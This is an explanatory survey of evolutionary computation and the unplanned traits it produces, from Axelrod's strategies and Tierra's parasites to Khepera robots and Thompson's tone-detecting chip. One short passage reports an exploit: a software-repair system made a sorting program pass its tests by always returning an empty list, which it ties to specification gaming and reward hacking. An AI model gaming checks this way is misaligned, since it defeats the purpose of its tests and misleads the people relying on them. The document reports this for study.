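# Evolutionary computation as a way of discovering agent traits that designers did not specify

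## How artificial evolution produces traits that nobody specified

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on biological evolution. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, tests each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the cycle, often hundreds or thousands of times. Engineers use these methods to design lenses, circuits and other devices, and biologists use them to study evolution faster than living organisms allow. The candidates can also be agents, meaning robots, simulated animals or programs that sense their surroundings and act on them. The designer specifies how to judge an agent's performance but not how the agent should achieve it. Agents evolved this way have developed ways of moving, sensing and signalling that no one planned.

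Several groups came up with the idea of artificial evolution independently in the 1950s and 1960s. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed the evolution strategy, which samples random variations around a set of numbers and moves the set towards the variations that scored well. In the United States, John Holland introduced the genetic algorithm, which works on a whole population and also mixes the descriptions of different parents.

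### The steps of a genetic algorithm

1. The designer chooses an encoding, that is, a way of writing any candidate as a string of numbers or symbols.
2. The computer fills a first population with random strings.
3. It builds the candidate that each string describes, runs it in a test environment and records a score. The rule that computes the score is the fitness function.
4. It selects parents, giving strings with higher scores a better chance. Weak strings usually keep some chance too, which preserves variety.
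5. It cuts two parent strings at the same place and joins the front of one to the back of the other. This is crossover, and it gives a child some traits from each parent.
6. It changes a few symbols in the children at random. This is mutation.
7. The children replace the old population and the computer returns to the third step, until the scores stop rising or the time runs out.

In terms borrowed from biology, the genotype is the string, or encoded description, that the computer copies and mutates, and the phenotype is the body, controller and behaviour that the string produces. The controller turns sensor readings into actions. In many experiments it is a small neural network, a set of units joined by connections that each have a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes on the sum. In these experiments,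 the genotype is often just the list of weights.

Mutation and crossover change only the genotype, while the score depends only on what the phenotype does. No step in the loop takes into account how a candidate earns its score. Two robots that reach a target equally often are equally likely to become parents, even if they move differently.

There are two common ways to decide which candidates leave copies. One is a fitness function, which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares to horse breeding, in which people choose which animals mate according to their own aims. The other has no target or explicit score. Programs called digital organisms copy themselves and compete for scarce resources such as processor time or memory, and those that copy themselves successfully become common.

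An early example is Tierra, a system that the biologist Tom Ray built in 1990. It held a population of self-copying programs, deleted the oldest and the most error-prone, and copied imperfectly, so that new variants kept appearing. As Lehman and colleagues recount, Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies formed the first time the system ran without crashing. Among the inhabitants were parasites: short programs that lacked the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Being short, they were cheap to copy. Ray had written neither a parasite nor a score that favoured one. (Participants in a later debate about AI draw a similar distinction between breeder selection and ecosystem selection.)

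### One round of breeding with invented numbers

This example uses a small robot to show the whole evolutionary loop. The robot's wiring comes from *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002), but the population, scores and random draws are invented.

The robot has two wheels, each with its own motor, and two light sensors. A comparison of the sensors yields a single signal, *s*, which is 1 when the left sensor receives more light and 0 otherwise. Four weights, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, set the wheel speeds:

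left wheel = *a* × *s* + *c*

right wheel = *b* × *s* + *d*

Each weight is a whole number from −8 to 7. Since *s* has only two values, every genotype determines just two pairs of wheel speeds, one for light on the left and one for light on the right. A robot that drives forwards curves towards its slower wheel. The score is the number of times the robot reaches a lamp in a fixed period.

| Robot | Genotype (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Wheels (left, right) when the left is brighter | Wheels when the right is brighter | Movement | Score | Chance per draw |
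|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −6, −4, 2 | −1, −4 | −4, 2 | turns away from the brighter side | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0, 1, 6, 5 | 6, 6 | 6, 5 | almost straight | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | −4, 3, 6, 2 | 2, 5 | 6, 2 | steers towards the brighter side | 6 | 30% |
| 4 | 2, −1, 3, 7 | 5, 6 | 3, 7 | circles left, wide then tight | 8 | 40% |
| 5 | 1, 0, −5, −3 | −4, −3 | −5, −3 | reverses in circles | 2 | 10% |
| 6 | −2, 0, 4, 6 | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | circles left, tight then wide | 3 | 15% |

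The scores add up to 20, so a robot with a score of 8 has 8 chances in 20 of becoming a parent at each draw. Suppose the draws pair robot 4 with robot 3, robot 4 with robot 6, and robot 3 with robot 2. Each pair has two children. The cut falls after the second weight for the first pair, the first weight for the second pair, and the third weight for the last pair. Each of the children's 24 weights then has a one-in-eight chance of moving up or down by one, and in this round three of them do.

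| Parents | After crossover | After mutation | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 2, −1, 6, 2 | 2, **0**, 6, 2 | circles right |
| 4 and 3 | −4, 3, 3, 7 | no change | circles left |
| 4 and 6 | 2, 0, 4, 6 | no change | straight, or curving left |
| 4 and 6 | −2, −1, 3, 7 | −2, −1, **4**, 7 | circles left |
| 3 and 2 | −4, 3, 6, 5 | no change | steers, weakly to the right |
| 3 and 2 | 0, 1, 6, 2 | 0, 1, 6, **1** | circles right |

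These six replace their parents and go into the pen to be scored. Robot 3 steers and robot 4 circles, but both of their children circle, in opposite directions. To steer, a robot needs the left wheel to be faster in one pair of wheel speeds and the right wheel to be faster in the other. That depends on the combination of all four weights, and the cut separated weights that had worked together.

### Watson and Ficici's light-seeking robots

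The real experiment, at Brandeis University, used eight robots 12 centimetres across, with bodies made from plastic food containers. The robots drew power from an electrified floor as they drove around a pen of 130 by 200 centimetres with a lamp in the middle. When a robot reached the lamp, a built-in routine took it to a random spot at the edge of the pen, where it started again.

Watson and colleagues wanted evolution to take place among the robots themselves, without a central computer to choose parents. Each robot stored four weights and a score called its "energy", which was unrelated to its battery charge. Reaching the lamp raised the energy by 127 points, up to a maximum of 255. From time to time the robot broadcast one of its weights over a short-range infrared link, sometimes with a mutation that changed the weight by one. Each broadcast lowered its energy by one point. The more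 energy a robot had, the more often it broadcast and the less often it accepted a weight from another robot, so successful controllers spread through the population one weight at a time. Every weight started at zero, so the motors did nothing until mutations produced the first movements.

For comparison, the team designed a controller by hand. They based it on Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles*, which describes how a simple machine can follow light if each sensor speeds up the wheel on the opposite side. With a one-bit signal, the robot curves left while the left side is brighter, then right, and approaches the lamp along a gently winding path. The team tuned the weights until they could find none better, and intended the result as an upper bound.

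Within twenty minutes the evolving robots together reached the lamp about four times a minute, and over runs of 140 minutes they eventually exceeded the hand-designed controller's rate. With six runs of each, a statistical test gave a 93.5% probability that the evolved controllers were better, slightly below the customary 95%.

In many runs the population converged on looping, in which the robot always turns the same way and tightens or widens the curve according to the light. Some robots made a "back-stitch", reversing along a small arc to correct their heading. A few times, robots approached the lamp entirely in reverse.

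The looping robots took a less direct path to the lamp than the hand-built swaggering design, but they ran faster. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a swaggering robot at full speed travelled too far between readings, overshot, and sometimes missed the lamp altogether. The team discovered this while tuning the swaggering design and had to run it below the motors' top speed. Watson and colleagues suggested that a loop corrects the heading more reliably when readings are sparse. They also thought it might cope better with walls, collisions and small hardware differences between robots, and they noted that looping might simply take up a larger share of the possible weight settings. They offered these explanations as hypotheses for later testing, along with the possibility that their choice of parameters was responsible.

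Lehman and colleagues, including Watson, give a more confident account. They say that spinning occupies an extremely large part of the search space, while the classical solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part, and that spinning was more robust at high speed and across different robots. The claim about the search space can be roughly checked by counting. Four weights with 16 values each allow 65,536 genotypes. If wheel speeds simply equal the sums in the formulas above, 6,580 of these genotypes, about 10%, turn the robot towards the brighter side, whichever side that is. Some 45,800, about 70%, turn it the same way whichever side is brighter. Random variation therefore produces a robot that circles about seven times as often as one that steers. These figures do not measure how many working solutions of each type exist, because many settings in both groups would still miss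 the lamp, and a good swagger also needs forward motion and well-matched turns.

### What the designer fixes and what stays open

The Brandeis team didn't choose looping, but it chose nearly everything that made looping likely. The score counted arrivals at the lamp, regardless of route. The encoding allowed four whole numbers and one bit of sensory input, which ruled out memory, maps and any estimate of distance. The environment included the walls, seven other robots in the way, the motors' top speed and the sensors' reading rate. The team left open the path, the speed, and whether the robot arrived front or back first.

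A designer can also create a selection pressure without meaning to. Because the infrared link reached only a few centimetres, a robot that kept away from the others could not spread its weights, however often it found the lamp. Watson and colleagues caution that the need to stay near potential mates is itself a selection pressure and may conflict with the task.

Most experiments add another fixed element, a simulator, because testing thousands of candidates on real machines takes a long time. The population then adapts only to the simulator's simplified physics. A controller may come to depend on a feature of the simulation that the real world lacks, and fail when researchers load it into a robot. The Brandeis team used real robots throughout partly to avoid this failure.

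### Valid solutions, by-products and exploits

An unspecified trait is a feature of an evolved agent that the designer did not explicitly include in the fitness function or the encoding. These traits differ in how they relate to the designer's purpose.

The researchers did not foresee looping, but it is a valid solution because the robots reached the light, as the researchers wanted.

A by-product is a trait that contributes nothing to the score but persists for some other reason. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated swimming creature, bred by Peter Krcah, with a small fin on its back that seemed carefully placed but had no apparent use. The fin began as a large random block in an early ancestor. The block later got in the way of swimming, but mutations could not delete body parts, so successive mutations shrank it to the smallest permitted size and moved it to where it did the least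 harm.

Over the generations, evolved computer programs fill up with junk code that researchers can remove without changing what the programs do. The junk does not raise a program's score, but it lowers the chance that a random change will hit a part that matters. Programs with more junk therefore have more undamaged offspring, and the programs in the population grow longer. Each program still works as before, but the added length drastically slows the search.

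An exploit earns a high score while defeating the purpose of the score. One system that evolves software repairs "fixed" a faulty sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. Later writers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

Whether an evolved behaviour is a valid solution or an exploit depends on the designer's intentions, which are not part of the algorithm. If the Brandeis robots had carried a camera on the front for photographing the lamp, backing into the light would have been an exploit, even with the same weights and scores. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a rising score which of the two has evolved, and someone has to look at the behaviour and compare it with what the score was meant to reward.

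### Why the author of an algorithm can be surprised by it

The person who writes an algorithm may not know what it will do, because even a short list of unambiguous instructions can have complicated results. Lehman and colleagues cite a well-known result in computer science, which they trace to Alan Turing's work of 1936: for many programs, the only way to learn the outcome is to run them.

The gap is easy to see in artificial evolution, because the author writes the procedure for choosing among candidates, not the candidates. A network with four weights has 65,536 genotypes, which a single robot could in principle test in about 45 days at one minute each. A network with a hundred such weights has around 10<sup>120</sup>, far too many to test. Even a complete list of weights would not have been enough to predict the loops, since their advantage seems to have come from how motor speed, sensor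 timing and crowding combined in one particular pen. Watson and colleagues remark that such details make both simulation and design by hand difficult.

Surprise also depends on the observer, and it fades quickly. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome obvious once someone has explained it. Counting the circling and steering genotypes takes a few lines of arithmetic, but only someone who already knows to ask about circling would think to do it. The Brandeis team knew their robots as well as anyone could, yet they had set down Braitenberg's design as the upper bound.

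## Evolved strategies, robots and circuits, 1987 to 2000

Engineers at first used genetic algorithms mainly to improve designs they already had. David Goldberg's 1983 doctoral thesis, for example, applied one to the operation of gas pipelines. From the late 1980s, several researchers instead chose a task and a set of parts, and let the search determine how the parts would perform the task. Their agents included strategies for a game, programs in a computer's memory, small robots and a silicon chip. In the same years, Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures together with their controllers, and a group at the University of Sussex evolved robots that steered by sight.

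### Axelrod's strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the repeated version, the same pair plays many rounds, so each player can respond to what the other did earlier.

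Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments between strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which he had invited academics and computer hobbyists to submit. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, then tried a genetic algorithm that began with random strategies.

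He let each strategy remember three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A string of 64 letters, each a C for cooperate or a D for defect, gives the next move for every history. A new game has no history, so six more letters supply both players' moves in three imaginary earlier rounds. The whole genotype has 70 letters, which allows about 10<sup>21</sup> different strings. One of them is tit for tat, which has a C for the 32 histories in which the other player cooperated in the last round and a D for the remaining 32.

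Each population had 20 strategies. Every strategy played 151 rounds against each of eight entries from the second tournament. Axelrod chose these eight because a strategy's results against them predicted its results against the whole field almost perfectly. A strategy's score was a weighted average of the points it earned. A strategy with an average score mated once, and one that scored a standard deviation above the average mated twice. Axelrod ran the algorithm for 50 generations, so each run tested at most a thousand strategies, and he repeated the experiment 40 times.

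In most runs the population converged on something very like tit for tat. The typical evolved strategy scored about as well, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time. Five responses appeared in the vast majority of individuals:

| Last three rounds, oldest first | Evolved response | Axelrod's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated each time | Cooperate | Don't rock the boat |
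| Both cooperated twice, then the opponent alone defected | Defect | Be provocable |
| The player alone defected, then the opponent alone defected, then both cooperated | Cooperate | Accept an apology |
| The opponent alone defected, then both cooperated twice | Cooperate | Forget |
| Both defected each time | Defect | Accept a rut |

Axelrod had not thought that evolution could do much better than tit for tat, but in 11 of the 40 runs it did. The median strategy in those populations scored at least 450 points, against 428 for tit for tat. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, then used the opponent's response to identify its type. They kept exploiting one of the eight opponents, which gained them points. With most of the others they made amends and settled into mutual cooperation, although they cooperated somewhat less with two of them. No human contestant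 had submitted a strategy that could do this. Defecting in the first round also broke the rule Axelrod considered the most important lesson of the tournaments, never to be the first to defect.

He did not conclude that the new strategies were better in general, because they had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions and would probably do worse elsewhere. In a population where losers die out, their success would also make the opponent they exploited rare, and they would lose their advantage. *Sophisticated IPD strategies beat simple ones* (2017) described more elaborate strategies trained with genetic algorithms and the related method of particle swarm optimisation. These won tournaments against a large library of opponents, so an advantage over simple rules does not have to depend on one exploitable player.

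The repeated runs also showed how much of the result was accidental. A population that had settled on reciprocity rarely left it. Mutation could easily produce an opening defection, but defecting lowered a strategy's score unless it already had a way to use the information it gained. With only a few runs, Axelrod might have concluded that reciprocity was the best answer to these opponents. The six letters for the imaginary history became fixed early in each run, at values that differed between runs. They only had to stay constant so that the other 64 could adapt to them. A trait that every member of a population shares may therefore have no advantage over the alternatives.

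Axelrod also did ten runs in which the evolving strategies played one another instead of the eight tournament entries. Cooperation fell at first, because few players in a random population respond to what others do, and defecting is the best choice against an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations the trend reversed. Strategies that returned cooperation spread because they did well with each other and didn't let defectors exploit them for long.

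### Tierra and Avida

In those last runs, members of the population played against each other, but Axelrod's program still counted points and chose parents. Tierra, Tom Ray's system of self-copying programs, did neither. It also had no fixed population size or number of generations, since programs copied themselves at their own pace while there was room in memory.

Ray wrote only the first program. According to a project summary from the festival Ars Electronica, the program is 80 instructions long and contains only the code for self-replication. It determines its own size and location, then copies itself, one instruction at a time, to another place in memory. The program is both genotype and phenotype because the instructions it copies are the same ones the computer runs.

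The parasites came from the way these programs find their own parts. An ordinary program jumps to a numbered address, but a Tierra program searches for a pattern made of two kinds of instruction that do nothing when run, written as 0 and 1. In the ancestor, 48 of the 80 instructions are of this type, in groups of four that mark twelve places in the code (Ray, 1995). The pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program.

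These two patterns differ by one symbol. If a mutation changes the third symbol of 1100, the start of the copying routine looks like the end of the program. The program then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produces a 45-instruction offspring that lacks the copying routine. The offspring still searches for 1100. When the search reaches a neighbour's code, the offspring uses the neighbour's copying routine to copy itself, and can start a line of parasites.

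Parasites could not multiply without hosts, so the size of each population affected the other, and the two entered an evolutionary arms race. Ray reports that some communities later evolved programs that could reproduce only in cooperative groups, which cheats then invaded. Programs also became shorter, and the smallest that could copy itself without a host had 22 instructions.

The parasites were possible because Ray's design let programs run their neighbours' code and let the search for a pattern continue past a program's own boundary. If either feature had been missing, a program that lost its copying routine would have had no descendants.

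Avida, which Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami began at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, developed this approach into a tool for controlled experiments. Each program has its own processor and protected memory, and it places offspring nearby on a grid. Experimenters can give extra processor time to programs that perform chosen calculations, so programs are again somewhat like entries being scored, although they still copy themselves. In 2003, Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study the evolution of a complicated logical operation that the ancestor could not perform. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned processor time, and in none of 50 when only the complicated one did.

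### Khepera robots that navigate and recharge

Khepera is a round robot 55 millimetres across, built at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. It has two wheels, each with its own motor, and eight infrared sensors, six on one side and two on the other, that detect objects within a few centimetres. Floreano and Mondada used it for two experiments in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996). They wrote a detailed score for the behaviour they wanted in the first experiment, then simplified the score and made the surroundings richer in the second.

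The first task was to drive around a corridor without hitting the walls. At every step the robot earned

Φ = *V* × (1 − √Δ*v*) × (1 − *i*)

and its score was the average of Φ over all steps. All three variables run from 0 to 1:

- *V* is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, whichever way they turn. It rewards speed.
- Δ*v* is the difference between the wheel speeds, counting backward rotation as negative. A robot driving straight has a Δ*v* of 0. A robot spinning on the spot has a high *V* but also a high Δ*v*, so it earns little. The square root makes even slight curves expensive: a Δ*v* of 0.04 costs 20% of the points.
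- *i* is the reading of the most active infrared sensor. It approaches 1 as the robot nears a wall, which takes the score towards 0.

Because the terms are multiplied, a robot cannot make up for failing one by doing well on another. A robot moving at three-quarters speed, with a Δ*v* of 0.04 and a sensor reading of 0.3, scores 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42.

The genotype was a list of 20 numbers, the weights and thresholds of a small neural network connecting the sensors to the motors. In each generation, a computer loaded 80 of these networks into the same robot, one at a time, and let each drive for 80 steps of about a third of a second. Each generation took 40 minutes. By the fiftieth of 100 generations, the best networks drove smooth laps without touching the walls.

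The formula gives the same score for driving in either direction, but the population soon settled on driving with the six-sensor side in front. Networks that drove the other way got stuck in corners that the two sensors on that side could not detect. The best robots also kept to about three-quarters of their top speed, which the formula did not specify either. That speed suited the range of their sensors and the rate at which the network updated.

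For the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada removed the term for straight driving from the fitness function, leaving Φ = *V* × (1 − *i*). They put the robot in a 40 by 45 centimetre arena with a lamp tower in one corner and a black patch of floor beneath it. They also added two light sensors, a sensor for detecting the patch, and a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, about 20 seconds. Driving onto the patch recharged the battery instantly. A run ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps, and the robot scored no fitness while on the patch.

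A robot could do reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena until its battery ran out. But the final score was the total divided by 150, so a robot that never recharged could reach at most a third of the theoretical maximum. Recharging earned no points directly, but it gave the robot more time to score.

The network, described by 102 numbers, now had twelve inputs, five intermediate neurons with connections back to themselves and each other, and two motor outputs. Floreano and Mondada evolved a population of 100 for 240 generations in a dark room. The run took ten days, and they went in only to replace blown bulbs. They estimated that it would have taken about six years with a real battery.

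The best robot of the last generation drove around the arena at nearly full speed, returned to the patch with about a tenth of its battery left, less than two seconds before it would run out, and then immediately turned and left. When the researchers placed it at several points equally far from the patch, it avoided the patch with a full battery and drove straight there with a low one. With the lamp off, it drove normally until the battery ran low, then began to circle in the middle of the arena, as if searching for the light.

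Floreano and Mondada recorded the five intermediate neurons during these drives. One neuron's activity stayed low and steady until the battery became critical, then rose steadily until the robot reached the patch. The researchers then held the feedback connections at a constant value, put the robot at regularly spaced points and took a single reading at each. In this test, the same neuron's activity varied with location in an orderly way, like a map of the arena, and the map changed with the direction the robot faced. The neuron both tracked the battery and represented position, but each test revealed only one of these roles. The researchers compared it to cells in the rat hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place, but stressed that the resemblance was only functional.

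They described finding the charger and returning on time as "sub-goals created by the agent itself". The recordings do show more than a fixed reaction to light, because the robot took different routes through the same surroundings at different battery levels. However, evolution only discovered how to combine cues that the designers had already chosen. They had placed a lamp above the charger and given the robot sensors for the lamp, the black floor and the battery.

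The robot missed the patch from a few starting positions, usually by millimetres. A second run from different starting weights produced comparable results in 150 generations. Obstacles made the task much harder. With obstacles present from the beginning, no robot learned to return regularly. When the team added them later, the best robots could reach the patch from only a few starting positions after almost 1,000 hours of evolution. Floreano reported in *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* that populations that already knew how to return adapted quickly to other changes in the environment.

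### The reality gap

A single experiment on a real robot had taken ten days, which made simulators attractive, but controllers evolved in simulation might fail on a real robot, a problem researchers call the reality gap. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors give unreliable readings and real movement is hard to model. Several attempts supported his warning. Controllers evolved in a crude simulation of a Lego robot behaved quite differently on the real one. Controllers evolved in a simulation based on sampled sensor readings from a Khepera robot also transferred poorly, but they recovered after a few more generations on the robot itself.

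Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), tested whether adding random noise to a simulator could narrow the gap between simulation and reality. They simulated the Khepera robot with equations fitted to measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and approaching a lamp. One version of the simulator had no noise, another had the amount measured on the real robot, and a third had twice that amount. They did five runs for each task at each noise level. Each run had a population of 64, allowed up to 1,000 fitness tests, and took an hour or less on a workstation.

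The researchers then loaded the evolved networks into a real Khepera robot. They themselves rated, out of ten, how good the simulated behaviour was and how closely the real behaviour matched it.

| Task | Noise in the simulator | Average quality | Average match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
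| Approaching a lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Approaching a lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Approaching a lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best average in every column. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each setting had five runs and the people who built the simulator gave the marks, but the behaviour of individual robots shows how the advantage arose. In the simulator without noise, one robot circled the arena forever by turning exactly 90 degrees at every corner. The real Khepera never turned the same angle twice, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where its controller did not respond to them. When the simulator includes noise, such a strategy fails during evolution and leaves few descendants.

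Too much noise in the simulator led one network to depend on the noise itself. The network drove the robot towards the lamp only when both light sensors gave a strong enough signal, but when the robot faced the lamp directly, both signals were slightly too weak. In the simulator with double noise, random fluctuations often pushed the signals over the threshold and the robot moved forward. On the real robot they rarely did, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away.

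Jakobi and colleagues thought that accurate simulation would become impractical for more complicated robots and surroundings. In 1997 Jakobi proposed modelling only the features that the robot needs for its task and varying everything else so much that no controller can succeed by depending on it. This makes a simulator easier to build, but the designer has to decide in advance which features matter. Scheper and de Croon (2017), in *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, still called the transfer from simulation to real robots one of the field's major challenges.

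### Thompson's tone-detecting chip

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip, without simulation. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of cells whose connections software can rearrange. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. The genotype was 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, which set what each cell did and where its signals went. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other.

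The task would have been simple with a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responded within a few nanoseconds, whereas one wave of the slower tone lasted a millisecond, hundreds of thousands of times longer. Many people told him the experiment could not work.

Thompson tested each circuit with ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. The score was the difference between the average output for one frequency and the average for the other, so it did not matter which tone produced the high voltage. An earlier version, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson also adjusted the final formula so that a circuit that merely passed its input to its output earned nothing, because the population otherwise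 got stuck on such circuits.

The population had 50 circuits. The best circuit in each generation passed unchanged into the next, and crossover and mutation produced the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input. By generation 2,800, the output was low for the slow tone and high for the fast one, with brief errors, and around generation 4,100 the last errors disappeared. Thompson stopped at 5,000 generations, after two to three weeks.

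To find out which cells the final circuit used, Thompson disabled them one at a time by holding their output constant, and left them disabled if performance did not suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells proved necessary, and some of those had no connected path to the circuit's output. Disabling some of these unconnected cells caused small faults, such as stray pulses or a delay when the tone changed, and disabling another severely damaged performance. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he did not establish which.

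The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees, centred on 31 °C, that the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Because the circuit had no clock, its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

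Moving the best circuit to a different corner of the same chip reduced its score by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The best circuit also worked less well on a second chip of the same model, which had not been used during evolution.

### Why evolved designs surprised engineers

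Thompson explained the result by comparing it with ordinary design. No engineer can calculate every electrical interaction in a chip, so engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect each other, and build larger units from them. In digital electronics they also treat every signal as on or off, and usually use a clock to give signals time to settle. These rules make a circuit predictable, but they also rule out most of what the silicon can do. The genetic algorithm required only a measurement of the circuit's output, not an understanding of how the circuit worked, so Thompson could leave the rules out. Oscilloscope recordings from the middle of the run show waveforms that would seem absurd to a digital designer.

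These results challenged the assumption that a working design must follow principles its designer could state. Axelrod had believed that a good strategy should never defect first, and many people had expected the tone task to be impossible with the parts available. Both successful designs broke a rule drawn from human experience. Thompson also thought his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need, but he did not make that comparison and admitted that an exceptional engineer might prove him wrong.

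Unconstrained circuits were hard to use in practice mainly because they fit the conditions of their test too closely. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, from different production batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring each design on all of them. Like Jakobi's noise, this would keep a design from depending on details that change between settings. Thompson thought it might work, but said success was not certain because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

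## Evolved vision, from the first robots to simulated eyes, 1993 to 2025

The Khepera robots had sensors in fixed positions, and evolution could change only what the network did with the readings. A designer can also encode the sensors in the genotype, so that selection acts on their number, position and sharpness. Vision suits this kind of experiment because an image contains far more information than most tasks need, and a small robot has to ignore most of it. Between 1993 and 2025, researchers let evolution determine which parts of an image a robot used, how a program interpreted the image, where a camera looked, and finally the structure of the eye.

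### The Sussex robots

In the early 1990s most mobile robots navigated with whiskers, bumpers or ultrasound. These sensors were reliable only at short range, so robots often followed walls. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, argued that more sophisticated navigation needs information from further away. A camera can provide it and, unlike ultrasound, uses no energy to send out signals.

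The designer of a robot's visual system has to decide how many pixels it needs, how to arrange them, how wide the view should be, and whether some parts should be sharper than others. These choices affect each other and the rest of the robot. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs and twenty parts in 190, and some interactions happen only through the robot's surroundings. Cliff and colleagues therefore expected design by hand to become prohibitively difficult as robots took on more complicated behaviour. They treated the sensor settings as part of the control system and evolved them together with the neural network. Receptors are useful only if they cover the relevant part of the scene and the network responds to them.

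The team also wanted to keep its own assumptions out of the search. Rodney Brooks had proposed evolving robot programs in a high-level language, in which one instruction stands for a group of simpler operations. Cliff and colleagues objected that these groups favour some evolutionary paths over others and build in the designer's prejudices. They preferred networks of simple units, with genotypes that could grow longer, so the search could start with a few genes and add more if these raised the score.

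Their first experiments used simulated robots with a few touch sensors and extremely low-resolution vision. Robust controllers that relied on vision evolved even though the score did not explicitly require the robot to use it. Simulating vision accurately was difficult, so the team built equipment that replaced the simulated sensors and motors with real ones.

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff described the results in their 1994 paper *Seeing the Light*. The robot hung from a gantry, an overhead frame whose motors moved the robot around an arena as if it were driving. A camera pointed down at a tilted mirror, which turned to show the view ahead. The genotype described the network and the position and size of a few circular patches in the camera image. The network received only the brightness of each patch.

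After the population had evolved to approach simpler targets, the researchers fixed a white triangle and a white rectangle to the wall. A robot gained points for being close to the triangle and lost them for being close to the rectangle. The score did not include edges, corners or any other way of telling the shapes apart.

One successful controller used just two patches of the image. The robot drove forwards when one patch was bright and the other dark, which happened at the slanting edge of the triangle. The rectangle's vertical edge did not produce this combination in the same way. The robot therefore solved the task without recognising triangles in general, and it would presumably have approached another shape with a similar slanting edge. Selection favoured any method that distinguished the two pieces of paper in that arena, whereas an engineer would probably have started with the whole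 image and a procedure for identifying shapes.

### Evolved image processing and active vision

The Sussex team evolved the whole link from image to motors, whereas Martin (2001), in *The Simulated Evolution of Robot Perception*, evolved only the part that interprets the image. He used genetic programming, a form of genetic algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs. Each program received a camera image and had to estimate the distance to the nearest object in several directions.

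Martin collected images from the robot's camera and worked out the correct distances by hand. A program's score depended on how closely its estimates matched his, so the robot did not have to drive during evolution. He narrowed the search by making every program view the image through a small window that moved vertically over it. After evolution, he wrote obstacle-avoidance software that used the best programs and tested the result on the robot.

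The evolved programs worked about as well as existing hand-written systems, but they did not share a method. One was a mathematical formula that fed its results back into itself. Another was a series of if-statements that combined up to five statistics of the image. The programs compensated for peculiarities of the camera and relied on regularities of the surroundings, so they would be less dependable in a building without those regularities.

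Martin's restrictions were important. When he allowed a much more general kind of program, the genetic algorithm could not find a workable one from scratch. He then gave it a rough solution of his own as a starting point, and evolution reduced that program's error rate by a factor of 5.8.

In Martin's system, the image was fixed before the program processed it. In *Coevolution of Active Vision and Feature Selection* (2004), Dario Floreano and three colleagues evolved small networks that both interpreted an image and controlled the movement of an artificial retina. The tasks were to distinguish shapes at different positions and sizes, to drive a simulated car, and to steer a robot with a movable camera.

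The networks became sensitive to simple features such as edges and corners, and evolved movements that brought those features to a useful part of the retina and kept them there. A network with a fixed view has to recognise a shape wherever it appears in the image. A network that moves the retina first can make many different images look alike, so it needs only a very simple connection between vision and movement. Randall Beer's simulated object-catching agent, later analysed in detail, also moved to tell objects apart.

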